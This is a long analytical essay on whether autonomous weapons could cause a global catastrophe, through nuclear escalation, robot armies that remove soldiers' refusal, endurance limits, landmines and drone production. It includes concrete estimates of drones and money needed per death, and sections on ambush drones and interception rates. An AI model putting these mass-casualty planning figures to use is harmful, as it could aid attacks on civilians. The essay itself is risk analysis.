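In a reply under his essay, evidently his own, Aguirre concedes much to the view that replication is decisive. He writes that unless autonomous weapons are self-replicating, they would create a risk of global catastrophe mainly through escalation to nuclear war, at least in the medium term. He calls this an intuition and asks for other scenarios. But he had worked out what it would cost to kill 100,000 people, and his reply suggests that he did not expect drones alone to kill on a global scale any time soon.

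Aguirre argues that autonomous weapons could lead to escalation. Commanders want to predict what their own weapons will do, but when those weapons fight other autonomous weapons, an enemy who can predict them can beat them. Armed forces are therefore under pressure to make their weapons unpredictable, as well as faster than the enemy's. Aguirre fears that these weapons will react to one another in ways nobody foresaw, too quickly for anyone to step in. He also expects governments to use force more readily when it puts none of their soldiers at risk.

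Aguirre puts the deaths from a large nuclear war at 1 billion to 7 billion in the first year, and cites estimates of 0.5 to 20 percent for the chance of such a war between global powers over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, for example from 5 percent to 5.5 percent, the expected loss would range from 500,000 lives (1 billion × 0.005 × 0.1) to 140 million (7 billion × 0.2 × 0.1), which Aguirre rounds to 150 million.

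Supporters of autonomous weapons hope that they will save soldiers' lives, and Aguirre compares the two effects. Suppose that using machines in a war would save D soldiers but raise the probability of a nuclear war that kills M people by x. On average, the exchange costs lives whenever

x × M > D

If D is 50,000 and M is 1 billion, the break-even value of x is one in 20,000, so even an increase that small in the chance of nuclear war would cancel out the benefit.

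The arithmetic is right, but it also implies that autonomous weapons would save between 500,000 and 140 million lives if they made nuclear war a tenth less likely. Aguirre assumes an increase for the sake of the calculation and does not derive it from evidence. His critic in the discussion thought this assumption was too pessimistic, because leaders may be under less pressure to retaliate when the first losses are machines. The critic also calculated that if automation prevented a quarter of the 87,000 deaths a year in wars involving states, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. That is more than the low end of Aguirre's range, but far below the 40 million or so that the critic took as a middle value. The critic eventually agreed that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the weapons' direct effects.

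Scharre found the swarms in *Slaughterbots* fanciful, but he takes escalation seriously. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he raised the possibility of a "flash war" of the kind Aguirre fears, and Aguirre quotes Scharre's dissertation as concluding that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability. The two sides of the *Slaughterbots* dispute are therefore closer on escalation than on anything in the film.

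Maas and colleagues also rate nuclear escalation as the larger danger, but they are mostly concerned with AI in and around nuclear command. They describe six routes to war:

- A state could let AI authorize launches or choose targets.
- AI could speed up a crisis until leaders have too little time to think.
- It could fail in a supporting system, such as the power grid or the transport of warheads.
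- It could fill the information that leaders rely on with falsehoods.
- Attackers could use it to break into command networks.
- It could help one side find the other's nuclear forces, for instance with naval drones that track submarines, and so make a first strike more tempting.

Only the last of these clearly involves autonomous vehicles, and even those need not be armed. The first is also less likely than it sounds, because few states seem interested in automating the decision to launch. So the chapter strongly supports the claim that AI near nuclear weapons is more dangerous than drone swarms, but offers much weaker support for the claim that autonomous weapons would start the war.

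According to Small Wars Journal's *Cheap Drones, Priceless Targets* (2025), Ukraine used 117 cheap drones in June 2025 to cripple a third of Russia's bomber fleet overnight. This offers a little evidence for the escalation case. The bombers are part of Russia's nuclear forces, so small drones can evidently reach the kind of target that might provoke a nuclear response. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but this was a single raid that people planned and ordered. A raid that machines began by mistake during a crisis might end differently.

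The number of deaths is also disputed. Maas and colleagues report that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the countries it targeted. Estimates in the billions depend heavily on nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals. With 285 million deaths, Aguirre's calculation gives an expected loss of about 140,000 to 5.7 million lives, which is much lower than with billions of deaths but still large.

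Autonomous weapons would not need to persist or self-replicate to cause a catastrophe through mass production or escalation to war. For example, a drone could start a nuclear war even if it had only ten minutes of battery left.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Aguirre sees a dilemma in giving the same job to machines. A weapon that can disobey an illegal order may also disobey a legal one, which makes it dangerous to its owners, but one that always obeys removes an existing barrier to atrocities.

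A commenter on his essay suggests that one of the most troubling effects of autonomous weapons could be to make a dictatorship's survival depend less on popular support, because a lasting worldwide dictatorship could ruin humanity's future even if it left most people alive. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that AI could concentrate power and make undemocratic governments more stable. Jones warns that autonomous weapons could pick out victims by ethnicity or political leaning where the data exist, and Aguirre thinks this would make using the weapons easier to justify.

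The need for people willing to kill has been an unreliable safeguard. Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing in 1989, and in Rwanda in 1994 at least half a million people were murdered in about 100 days, many with machetes. A robot force would make the most difference where soldiers would have refused, and nobody knows how often that is.

It is also unclear whether this route leads to a global catastrophe in the usual sense. Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the cases that need more study. Their threshold requires deaths in several regions of the world, so a genocide inside one country would not count however many people it killed. A worldwide dictatorship might not count either if it killed few people. Counting it would mean measuring catastrophe by lost freedom as well as by deaths.

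Persistence matters more for repression than for nuclear war, because repression has to last. A ruler with a robot army still needs people to charge, repair and replace the robots. Those people could strike, but they might be far fewer than today's soldiers, and a secret police could watch them more closely. If the robots could do more of their own upkeep, the ruler would have to keep fewer people loyal.

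### Why people might not stop

On both views, people stay involved. Mass production needs workers, materials and money, and a war needs leaders who keep fighting it. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that robots will not be building and launching other robots any time soon, and that "at some level a human is always involved." In principle, then, somebody could always close the factory, cut off the supply of chips or call a ceasefire.

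Governments may not want to stop making weapons. German arms production peaked in 1944, more than a year after the defeat at Stalingrad and under heavy bombing, because the government would not surrender and had the means to keep people at work. In an arms race, each side also has a reason to continue as long as the other does. To reach a deal, each must trust that the other has stopped.

Some people's consent also matters more than others'. Once ten million drones are in storage, the stockpile stays just as dangerous even if all the workers who made it resign, and by Aguirre's definition very few people need to agree to launch it. In a nuclear crisis, the people who could stop the escalation may have only minutes to do so, and may believe that the other side has already fired.

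Yet people who supply a war can run out of money, lose an election or lose the war, and their successors can give different orders. A population of machines that supplied and rebuilt itself would keep operating after any of these events.

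## How long robotic weapons can operate and what stops them

Munroe's reassurance that a robot revolt would soon run down depends on how long existing machines can operate without people. Most small attack drones would stop within minutes or hours, but landmines would last longer. Some uncrewed boats and solar aircraft can run for months, though most carry no weapons.

Short running times are an old problem. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015) puts endurance and range first among the technical challenges for military reconnaissance drones. The table gives rounded figures, mostly from manufacturers or armed forces. Most are based on good weather and no enemy fire.

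| Machine | How long it runs | Is it armed? | Who or what picks the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mavic 3, a small quadcopter | Up to 46 minutes | Not as sold, but soldiers add grenades | Operator |
| Switchblade 300 Block 20, a small attack drone | Over 20 minutes | Yes | Operator |
| Switchblade 600 Block 2, a larger attack drone | Over 50 minutes | Yes | Operator, with help from software |
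| Harpy, an anti-radar drone | About 9 hours | Yes | The drone's software |
| MQ-9A Reaper, a large drone | About 27 hours | Yes | Remote crew |
| Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot | About 2 days between services | Yes | Operator |
| Magura V5, an attack boat | About 60 hours | Yes | Operator |
| Orca, a large uncrewed submarine | Months | Designed to lay mines | People, who choose where to lay them |
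| Zephyr, a solar aircraft | 67 days in a 2025 flight | No | – |
| Saildrone Explorer, a wind-driven boat | Up to 12 months | No | – |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | About 15 hours in a 2025 test | Designed for a nuclear warhead | People, before launch |
| Antipersonnel landmine | Decades | Yes | Nobody: it explodes under whoever steps on it |

The Switchblade figures come from AeroVironment's product pages, *Switchblade® 300 Block 20* and *Switchblade® 600 Block 2*. The newer Switchblade 600 has larger wings and a bigger battery, which AeroVironment credits with a 20 percent gain in endurance. A gain of that size would extend a 40-minute flight to 48 minutes, and it would take about 20 such gains in a row to reach a day.

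Nuclear power removes a missile's fuel limit but adds little to its persistence. Russia's military chief said the nuclear-powered Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometers in its 2025 test, and its reactor could in principle keep it in the air much longer. But nobody can repair its single engine in flight, and the missile destroys itself when it attacks.

A drone's range can also increase while its endurance stays the same. A Ukrainian soldier interviewed for Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* says that better antennas and signal boosters let a Mavic that normally flies 3 kilometers fly 15 kilometers out and 15 back, if nobody jams it. Molloy also describes a Russian fixed-wing drone, the Molniya, that carries a smaller attack drone toward the target and releases it, which lets the smaller drone strike much deeper on the same battery.

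A machine can outlast its battery or fuel tank by lying dormant, gathering energy from its surroundings, or being serviced by people.

### Lying in wait

A machine that does nothing needs very little energy. A simple pressure mine needs none, because the victim's weight sets it off.

Drone crews in Ukraine have borrowed the idea. Both sides land small attack drones beside roads and launch them when a vehicle or patrol comes past. Most of these drones trail a fiber-optic cable back to the operator. A radio link would quickly drop once the drone was on the ground, below the operator's horizon. The cable keeps working there, uses less power and can't be jammed. A Ukrainian commander with the call sign Michael estimates that crews use up to 10 percent of fiber-optic drones this way, according to UNIAN's *"Міни, що літають", змінюють правила війни в Україні*, a summary of a Forbes article.

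Estimates of how long the drones can wait differ widely. Michael says they can wait for hours or a whole night. A Canadian drone expert quoted in Trench Art's *Russia's Best Drones Lie in Wait Beside the Road* says up to 12 hours. Dmitry Kuzyakin, who heads a Russian drone developer, claims up to a month in summer and about a week in winter, according to Khomenko's *What Are Russia's "Sleeper Drones"*.

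The claims may all be right if some drones keep their cameras on and others hibernate. Suppose a drone has a 50 watt-hour battery, enough for half an hour of flight at 100 watts. If its camera and electronics draw 2 watts, a 12-hour wait uses 24 watt-hours and leaves enough for about 15 minutes of flight. If it switches off almost everything and draws only 0.03 watts, it can wait 30 days on about 22 watt-hours. Kuzyakin's figure is therefore physically plausible, though Kuzyakin has a product to promote.

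The wait still takes a lot of human work. Someone has to study the enemy's routes, find a hiding place, land the drone without snagging the cable, and later activate it and choose the target. If the camera is on, someone also has to watch the screen for hours, and Michael calls operator fatigue one of the main problems. The cable usually limits the drone to within 5 to 10 kilometers of its crew, and 20 at most.

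A dormant drone is also easier to destroy than a buried mine. Even in sleep mode, its electronics give off heat that stands out on a thermal camera at night. Strong wind can wreck it or break the cable, according to 24 Kanal's *РЭБ больше не спасает*. The same article quotes a Ukrainian drone battalion that now assigns whole crews to find and destroy these drones, because Russia sets them out almost around the clock.

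Software that recognized targets could remove the need for both the cable and the tired operator. Michael thinks this is technically possible but objects that people would no longer choose the targets. The software would also let a drone wait, with nobody in contact with it, until its battery ran down. Once activated, though, the drone would have at most half an hour of flight and one warhead.

Armed ground robots can operate somewhat longer because their guns can fire repeatedly. A Ukrainian commander showed DW a tracked platform that carries a heavy machine gun and can stay on standby for a long time on battery power.

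The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, is probably the clearest example of an autonomous weapon that could last longer than hours. It sat in deep water for weeks or months, listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo at a target it had selected itself. But a ship, aircraft or submarine had to put each mine in place, and each mine had only one torpedo.

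### Living off sun, wind and waves

A machine that gathers its own energy can move again after it has used up its battery. How far it gets depends on how much power it needs and how much it can collect.

Take a quadcopter that needs 100 watts to hover and carries a solar panel that averages 2 watts over day and night. This is an illustration, not a real model. In a sunny place, the panel would be slightly smaller than a sheet of office paper. In a day it collects

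2 watts × 24 hours = 48 watt-hours

which is enough to hover for 0.48 hours, or about 29 minutes. The drone would spend the other 23 and a half hours sitting in the sun or the dark. To stay up all the time it would need 50 times as much panel, about the area of a double bed, and the panel would make it heavier and therefore hungrier for power.

At 40 kilometers an hour, a drone would cover 19 kilometers in 29 minutes of flight. Clouds, charging losses and the weight of the panel would reduce this distance, and Turchin expects self-charging drones to manage about 10 kilometers a day. At that rate, a drone would need more than a year to cross the United States. It could not cross an ocean, so it could not reach people on remote islands. Turchin adds that if an army lost track of such drones on a battlefield, they could wander for a long time.

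Some designs suit this purpose better than the quadcopter. The solar-powered Zephyr has long, thin wings, flies slowly above the weather and charges its batteries by day to get through the night. It weighs about 75 kilograms and has a wingspan of 25 meters, but can carry only a few kilograms of equipment. A single Hellfire missile, which Reapers carry, weighs nearly 50 kilograms. Solar aircraft can stay up for months largely because they carry so little, which makes them useful for surveillance and relaying messages but poor at attacking.

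Endurance is easier for boats than for aircraft because boats use no energy to stay afloat. The Saildrone Explorer sails on the wind and runs its electronics on sunlight, while the Wave Glider turns wave motion into thrust. Both can stay at sea for about a year. Boats can also carry more weight than solar aircraft, and in 2025 Saildrone and the arms company Lockheed Martin announced plans to put missile launchers on a larger model, the Surveyor. Such a boat could patrol for months before firing, but it would need to return to port for more missiles.

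These craft need people less often than a battery drone does, but technicians still launch them, watch them from shore, and bring them in to scrape off barnacles and replace worn parts. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark have built a drone that recharges by clamping onto overhead power lines. It could recharge this way only as long as people kept the power stations running.

### Two days at a time

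In the best-known case of a robot holding ground, a single Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, defended a position in Ukraine for 45 days in 2025. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that the operator sat about 10 kilometers away. Drones overhead watched for Russian soldiers, and the operator fired when a threat was confirmed. The army reported no Ukrainian losses at the position.

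The robot needed people to maintain and reload it every 48 hours during the 45 days, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. The robot's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said a crew based about 4 kilometers from the front did the work. Each service took about four hours at first and two after the unit bought more batteries, according to Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026), which retells his interview with Business Insider.

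This comes to about 22 services over the 45 days. Euromaidan Press reports in *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* that the gun holds 300 rounds. The gun could fire them all in less than a minute. Without the crew, the robot would have stopped working as a weapon by the third day. In the harm formula, servicing extended T, the robot's working life, and kept k, its rate of harm, from dropping to zero when the ammunition ran out.

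The account comes from the company that sells the robot and from the unit that ran it, and the unit had been raising money from the public, so the account probably shows the robot at its best. Even so, the army spokesperson told Washington Technology that there was never enough battery charge or ammunition.

Ordinary ground robots, which mostly carry supplies, do less well. A crew interviewed for Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* has robots that should go 20 kilometers on a charge, but their batteries drain much faster in deep mud and snow. One battery takes about four hours to charge, and the crew sometimes waits six to eight hours between trips. When a robot stalls, soldiers walk several kilometers under threat from drones to free it.

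A soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute said another Ukrainian unit sent a Termit robot on 18 trips in one month, for a total of 88.5 hours on the move. The robot averaged nearly five hours a trip but was moving for only about 12 percent of the month. Ukraine's defense minister said such robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in one month. Those missions required a great deal of charging, driving and repair, most of it done by people close to the front.

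Almost any machine can persist as long as people keep servicing it. Some of this work looks fairly easy to automate, such as swapping a battery on a prepared pad. Digging a stalled vehicle out of the mud, or finding out why it will not start, is much harder to automate.

### Wear and tear

Energy is only part of the problem, since machines also break. If a type of machine runs for M hours on average before it fails, and is equally likely to fail in any hour, the share still working after t hours is

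e^(−t/M)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that M is 100 hours. After 720 hours, or 30 days of continuous running, the share left is e^(−7.2), about 7 in 10,000. Half the machines would have failed within the first 69 hours. Of a million launched together, about 750 would be left at the end of the month even if nobody shot at them.

On the same assumption, a robot that worked as hard as the Termit would have about a 41 percent chance of getting through the month without a breakdown. Mechanics can repair a robot that breaks down, but in a fleet without repair, every breakdown is permanent. DW describes a ground robot named Dream that had already been hit twice and that mechanics could probably repair again.

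The machines last more days if they spend part of each day parked. The solar quadcopter in the earlier illustration flies only 0.48 hours a day, so it would take more than four years to fly 720 hours. About 7 in 10,000 would also reach that point if they never failed while parked, which is a generous assumption given rain, dust and aging batteries. The average drone would still fly for only 100 hours in its life, spread over about seven months.

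The result depends heavily on M. For half the machines to survive 720 hours, M would have to be about 1,040 hours. Some machines last far longer. A boat that stays at sea for a year runs for 8,760 hours, which is possible because it has few moving parts and no rotors spinning thousands of times a minute. Designers have little reason to make small attack drones this durable, because most will explode or crash within the hour.

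None of the machines in the table repairs itself. The long-lived ones only run longer before they need repair, which does not bring them much closer to a fleet that could operate indefinitely. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, lists self-repair alongside long-duration autonomy when it asks what a robot army would require. It considers it an open question when robots could operate at scale without human maintenance.

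### Why mines have not caused a global catastrophe

Mines are the best evidence of what persistent weapons do when they cannot multiply. In 2025, mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people, 84 percent of them civilians, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That was the highest total in five years. At least 65 states were confirmed or suspected to be contaminated, so the weapons are spread widely enough for a global catastrophe.

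Mines kill far too few people to count as a catastrophe. The Insider reports in *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* that they killed 1,955 people in 2025. Monitors recorded 47,904 deaths from 1999 to 2024, according to Common Dreams. The total is just under 50,000 deaths in 27 years. At the 2025 rate, a million deaths would take about 500 years.

Many accidents in remote places are never recorded, so the true number is higher, but the totals also include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs. In the 1990s, campaigners commonly estimated that mines killed or injured 26,000 people a year. Even if all of them had died, a million deaths would have taken nearly 40 years, far longer than the "several years" that Maas and colleagues allow for a global catastrophe.

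Landmines can work for decades, but most never kill anyone, mainly because a mine can only harm people who come near it. Suppose that 10 million mines are in the ground and kill 2,000 people a year. Each mine then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing someone in a given year, and about a 1 in 100 chance over 50 years.

People can also learn where mines are and keep away, but often they have to enter mined land because it may be their only farmland or their way to water. Casualties therefore depend heavily on people's movements. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, after the fighting had largely ended and refugees had begun to return, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Many of the mines had been there for years before the refugees returned.

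Mines don't replace themselves, so a cleared field stays clear unless somebody lays more. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 31 countries that had finished clearing their land of antipersonnel mines since 1999. The work is dangerous, and the report quotes one of its editors warning that it can take decades and enormous resources.

The number of mines in the ground can still grow, because people can lay them faster than others remove them. A researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times says almost two-thirds of Myanmar's townships now have some contamination. Poland and Finland have both left the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million of them, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. Some rules limit persistence by requiring certain mines to disable themselves after a set time.

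The record of mines is less reassuring about weapons that can search, since mines, as Turchin points out, cannot move to find new targets. If 10 million drones lasted as long as mines and each eventually found and killed one person, they would kill 10 million people, compared with about 100,000 killed over 50 years by the mines in the illustration. No existing drone comes close to combining a mine's lifespan with the ability to search for people. A small drone can wait for perhaps a month but search for only half an hour, and the machines that can travel for months are too few, too large or able to carry too little to hunt people one by one.

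## Whether a finite stock of drones could reach catastrophic scale

Small drones that can hunt for only half an hour would have to be used in large numbers to cause a catastrophe. In 2018, Turchin estimated how many it would take to kill every person on Earth, the most extreme case. This is still the closest study of the question.

### One drone for each person

Turchin rounds the world's population up to 10 billion and assumes that each drone destroys itself in killing one person. Small camera drones were on sale for $30 at the time, so the total cost is

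10 billion × $30 = $300 billion

Turchin thought this sum was more than a superpower would pay, and it covers only the drones. It also assumes that every drone works, finds a different person, and has already been carried within range. Small batteries lasted about ten minutes, which limited the drones to 1 to 2 kilometers, and Turchin expected the craft carrying them there to cost more than the drones themselves. A biological weapon might kill as many people for less than a thousandth of the price.

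The paper then looks ten years ahead. It takes $100 billion as the most a superpower would spend on such a weapon, because the largest military projects, such as a new series of nuclear submarines, cost about that much. This allows $10 per drone. To estimate how far the price could fall, Turchin uses a forecast that people would buy 67 million consumer drones in 2021, with sales doubling every two years, and a model of manufacturing costs in which a thousandfold increase in output cuts the cost of each unit to a seventh. In that model, each doubling of output lowers the unit cost by about 18 percent. If the cheapest drones cost just under $10 in bulk, a seventh of that is about $1.30, and $100 billion would buy more than 75 billion of them.

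The forecast was far too high. Maas and colleagues report sales of about 5 million consumer drones in 2020, less than a tenth of what Turchin's source forecast for 2021. The armed drones that Ukraine and Russia now use by the million cost about $500 each, 50 times Turchin's limit. But $100 billion may be too low a ceiling. The United States spent over $600 billion on its military in 2018, and a government that feared defeat in a world war might spend much more than in peacetime.

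### Five conditions and a 1 percent estimate

Turchin took five common objections to the idea of a drone catastrophe and turned each into a condition for one:

- Drones are expensive, so a basic one must cost less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- Superintelligence may come first, so it has to lag several years behind AI that can steer a small drone.
- Drones can't fly far, so they need a range of more than 1,000 kilometers, perhaps with the help of larger drones that carry them.
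- Defense is easy, so the swarms must be able to overcome it and must outnumber the targets it protects.
- Nobody is likely to build a huge drone army and use it on civilians, so there must be cheap production along with an arms race, a cyberattack or a mistaken command.

These conditions make sense for a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, but some are too strict for smaller ones. At $500 a drone, a government could buy 20 million drones for $10 billion.

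Turchin's forecast for AI has been more accurate than the one for drone sales. It allowed at least 5 to 10 years for engineers to fit the necessary AI onto a chip for small drones, and the Zaporizhzhia drone carried such a computer eight years after the forecast. But AI has improved much faster than drone prices have fallen, which makes the second condition harder to meet. If drones reach $1 only after superintelligence arrives, they will probably not be the main danger.

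Turchin puts the chance of extinction by this route at about 1 percent. The estimate appears in one sentence, without a calculation or a time period, next to a reference to a color-coded risk scale from another of Turchin's papers. The scenario has three steps: advanced AI is delayed, somebody builds enormous stockpiles of drones, and an accidental command sends them to attack everyone. The total would be about 1 percent if each step had a 22 percent chance given the steps before it, 0.1 percent if each had a 10 percent chance, and 12.5 percent if each had a 50 percent chance. Turchin gives no reason to prefer any of these values.

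The estimate is best read as "unlikely, but not negligible." Turchin thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. Turchin expects humanity could survive even if drones killed nine people in ten.

### The production objection

Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain enough drones. They cited a 2019 estimate by Jane's, a defense information company, that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The consumer market was about 5 million drones in 2020, and forecasters expected it to reach 9.6 million by 2030. Maas and colleagues conceded that if all the factories making consumer drones switched to weapons, an attack that killed a million people could become possible.

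The chapter's other objection is that states already have better ways to kill on this scale. It cites a 1969 United Nations study that put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometer at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological. Maas and colleagues warn that these figures are probably very out of date. They also quote Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone swarms, who thinks swarms could do as much damage as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not as much as most other major nuclear weapons. Armed forces might therefore use swarms alongside their nuclear weapons rather than in place of them.

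This is a good reason to doubt that a nuclear power would choose drones for a massacre. It applies less to a state without nuclear weapons, or to one that has already built the drones for an ordinary war.

Maas and colleagues allowed that a state preparing to fight an equally strong opponent might increase production quickly, and mentioned that in 2020 the US Navy had discussed "super swarms" of up to a million drones. Ukraine and Russia have since increased production far beyond that number.

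### Drone production in 2025 and 2026

Analysts cited in TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* (2026) say Ukraine built about 4 million drones in 2025 and expect it to build 5 or 6 million in 2026. Other estimates for 2026 are higher, though they count only first-person-view drones. Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026) gives 6 to 7 million, and Yegor Firsov, a former member of parliament now in the army, gives 8 to 9 million in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

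The figures differ partly because some count what factories make and others count what they could make. Factories reach capacity only if somebody pays for the drones. *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) reports that Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council put capacity at more than 8 million first-person-view drones a year, across 160 companies. In TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones*, President Volodymyr Zelensky gives a figure of 10 million drones of all kinds, soon to be 20 million.

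Russian First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said in June that the country's companies could supply more than 15,000 first-person-view drones a day, according to TASS's *FPV drone production capacity in Russia exceeds 15,000 units per day*. That would be about 5.5 million a year. In 2023, they made 15,000 a month. *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence believes Russia plans to make 7.3 million in 2026. All these numbers come from governments at war, which have reasons to exaggerate their own strength to impress the enemy and the enemy's strength to win aid.

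If Ukraine makes 6 to 9 million drones a year and Russia 5.5 to 7.3 million, together they make between 11 and 16 million. Jane's expected the whole world to buy 2,000 attack drones in a decade. At 14 million a year, Ukraine and Russia produce that many about every 75 minutes. Jane's presumably had larger and more expensive aircraft in mind, but small drones now cause most of the casualties.

China's output is harder to estimate. TechRadar gives a typical estimate of 2 million drones a year, mostly for civilian beginners. This is probably too low, since the world bought 5 million consumer drones in 2020 and Chinese companies dominate that market. China's parts may matter more than its finished drones, because drone makers elsewhere still depend on Chinese motors and batteries, according to Reuters. The same report shows that money alone does not produce drones quickly. The United States has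 by far the world's largest military budget, but its orders total fewer than 200,000 drones by February 2027.

### How many drones it takes to kill one person

The best data on this come from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch of the army that specializes in drones. From September to November 2026 they flew 435,700 strike missions, hit 188,145 targets and killed or wounded 50,289 Russian soldiers, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). That gives

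435,700 ÷ 50,289 ≈ 8.7 strike missions per casualty

Most casualties survive. In November, 7,354 (37 percent) of the 20,025 soldiers hit were killed, according to UA.News' *New Record* (2026). If the same share of casualties died throughout the fall, there were about 24 strike missions for each death.

This probably overstates the number needed to kill one person, because many of the missions targeted vehicles, other drones and equipment. Soldiers made up only 27 percent of the targets hit. It took 2.3 missions to hit a target of any kind. If missions against people succeeded equally often, each death took about six missions. Some of the drones also drop bombs and return, so a mission does not always use up a drone.

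Dividing factory output by deaths gives a higher number of drones per death. Ukraine made about 4 million drones in 2025, and its forces used drones to kill or critically wound 240,000 Russians, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Army of Drones bonus program delivers results*. That is 17 drones built for each serious casualty. For 2026, Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) gives the total up to October 27. At 6 to 9 million drones a year, factories would have built 4.9 to 7.4 million by then, or 16 to 25 per serious casualty. If 37 percent of these casualties died, factories built about 45 to 65 drones for each death. This is higher than 24 because it includes drones that broke, were used for pilot training or reconnaissance, or were still in storage.

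Taras Berezovets, a Ukrainian official, says Russia will now use up to 15 drones to kill a single Ukrainian soldier, according to UNIAN's *Россия готова отправлять до 15 БПЛА ради одного украинского солдата* (2026). Early in the war, Russia would not use even one drone on a lone soldier. Berezovets gave the figure as a sign of how cheap drones have become.

The Ukrainian numbers are unusually detailed, but they come from one side. Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) explains that units must provide video of each hit and earn points they can spend on more drones. This gives them a reason to keep good records, but also to count doubtful hits. If they overcount, the true number of drones per death is higher.

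It is also unclear how well the ratio would apply to civilians. Soldiers at the front are dug in, spread out and expecting an attack, so people in a city would be easier to hit, at least on the first day. But the same Ukrainian units flew 274,850 reconnaissance missions to find their targets, which were on average 3.55 kilometers away. An attacker on another continent would have much less help finding targets.

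LB.ua's *Сили безпілотних систем з вересня уразили майже 188 тисяч цілей* (2026) reports that the cost per casualty fell from $1,212 in September to $859 in November. With 37 percent of casualties dying, the November figure is about $2,300 per death, nearly six times Aguirre's $400. Even this may be too low, because the fall average of $1,050 per casualty comes to only about $120 per strike mission and so probably leaves out the missions against other targets. At $500 a drone and 24 drones per death, each death would cost $12,000.

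### Interception

These ratios already include drones that are jammed, shot down or otherwise lost at the front. Drones that cross a country to reach a city face air defenses along the way, and the millions of drones used at the front can't make such trips. Russia launched more than 100,000 drones at targets in Ukraine in 2025, compared with about 15,000 in 2023 and 2024 combined, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025).

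UA.News' *One target down every 41 seconds* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 122 of 168 drones, or 73 percent, in an attack on October 31. In another attack that night, it stopped 371 of 433, or 86 percent, with more than 40 still in the air when the count was published. Defenders stopped 82 percent across both attacks. At that rate, an attacker would have to send between five and six drones for each one that got through.

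Two attacks are a small sample. Ukraine has also had years of practice, so most countries would probably stop fewer drones at first. A country that had seen an attack coming and bought Ukraine's equipment might do about as well as Ukraine.

### The stock needed for a million or ten million deaths

The table multiplies these ratios by the number of deaths. The years show how long Ukraine and Russia together would take to build the stock at 14 million drones a year.

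| Assumption | Drones per death | Stock for 1 million deaths | Years to build | Stock for 10 million deaths | Years to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every drone kills one person | 1 | 1 million | 0.1 | 10 million | 0.7 |
| Missions against people succeed as often as others | 6 | 6 million | 0.4 | 60 million | 4 |
| All strike missions count | 24 | 24 million | 1.7 | 240 million | 17 |
| All drones built count | 45–65 | 45–65 million | 3–5 | 450–650 million | 32–46 |
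| All strike missions count, and air defenses stop 82 percent on the way | about 130 | 130 million | 9–10 | 1.3 billion | about 95 |

The most realistic range is probably 6 to 65 million drones for a million deaths and 60 to 650 million for ten million, not counting drones lost on the way. The last row is a rough guess at the effect of strong air defenses, because nobody has tried to send so many small drones over long distances.

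The war in Ukraine is the largest drone war in history, and it is confined to one region. At the 2026 rate, Ukraine's drones kill about 135,000 Russian soldiers a year, so they would take more than seven years to kill a million, even with thousands of experienced crews flying them against an army that keeps sending men toward them.

### Which limit matters most

Manufacturing is no longer the main obstacle to causing a million deaths with drones. At $500 each, the 6 to 65 million drones needed would cost $3 billion to $33 billion. Ukraine signed $7.5 billion of drone contracts in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026). The production objection was reasonable when Maas and colleagues made it, but it no longer holds at this threshold.

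Delivery is the harder problem. The Unmanned Systems Forces fly about 4,800 strike missions a day, and at that pace 24 million missions would take almost 14 years. Autonomy could remove the need for pilots, but to meet the definition of a global catastrophe, someone would still have to bring the drones within a few kilometers of victims in several regions of the world. Weight would not prevent this, since by Turchin's estimate a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tons, which large cargo ships could carry. Spreading them over many countries unnoticed would be much harder. A world war would make delivery easier, because armies on several continents would already have drones near large numbers of people.

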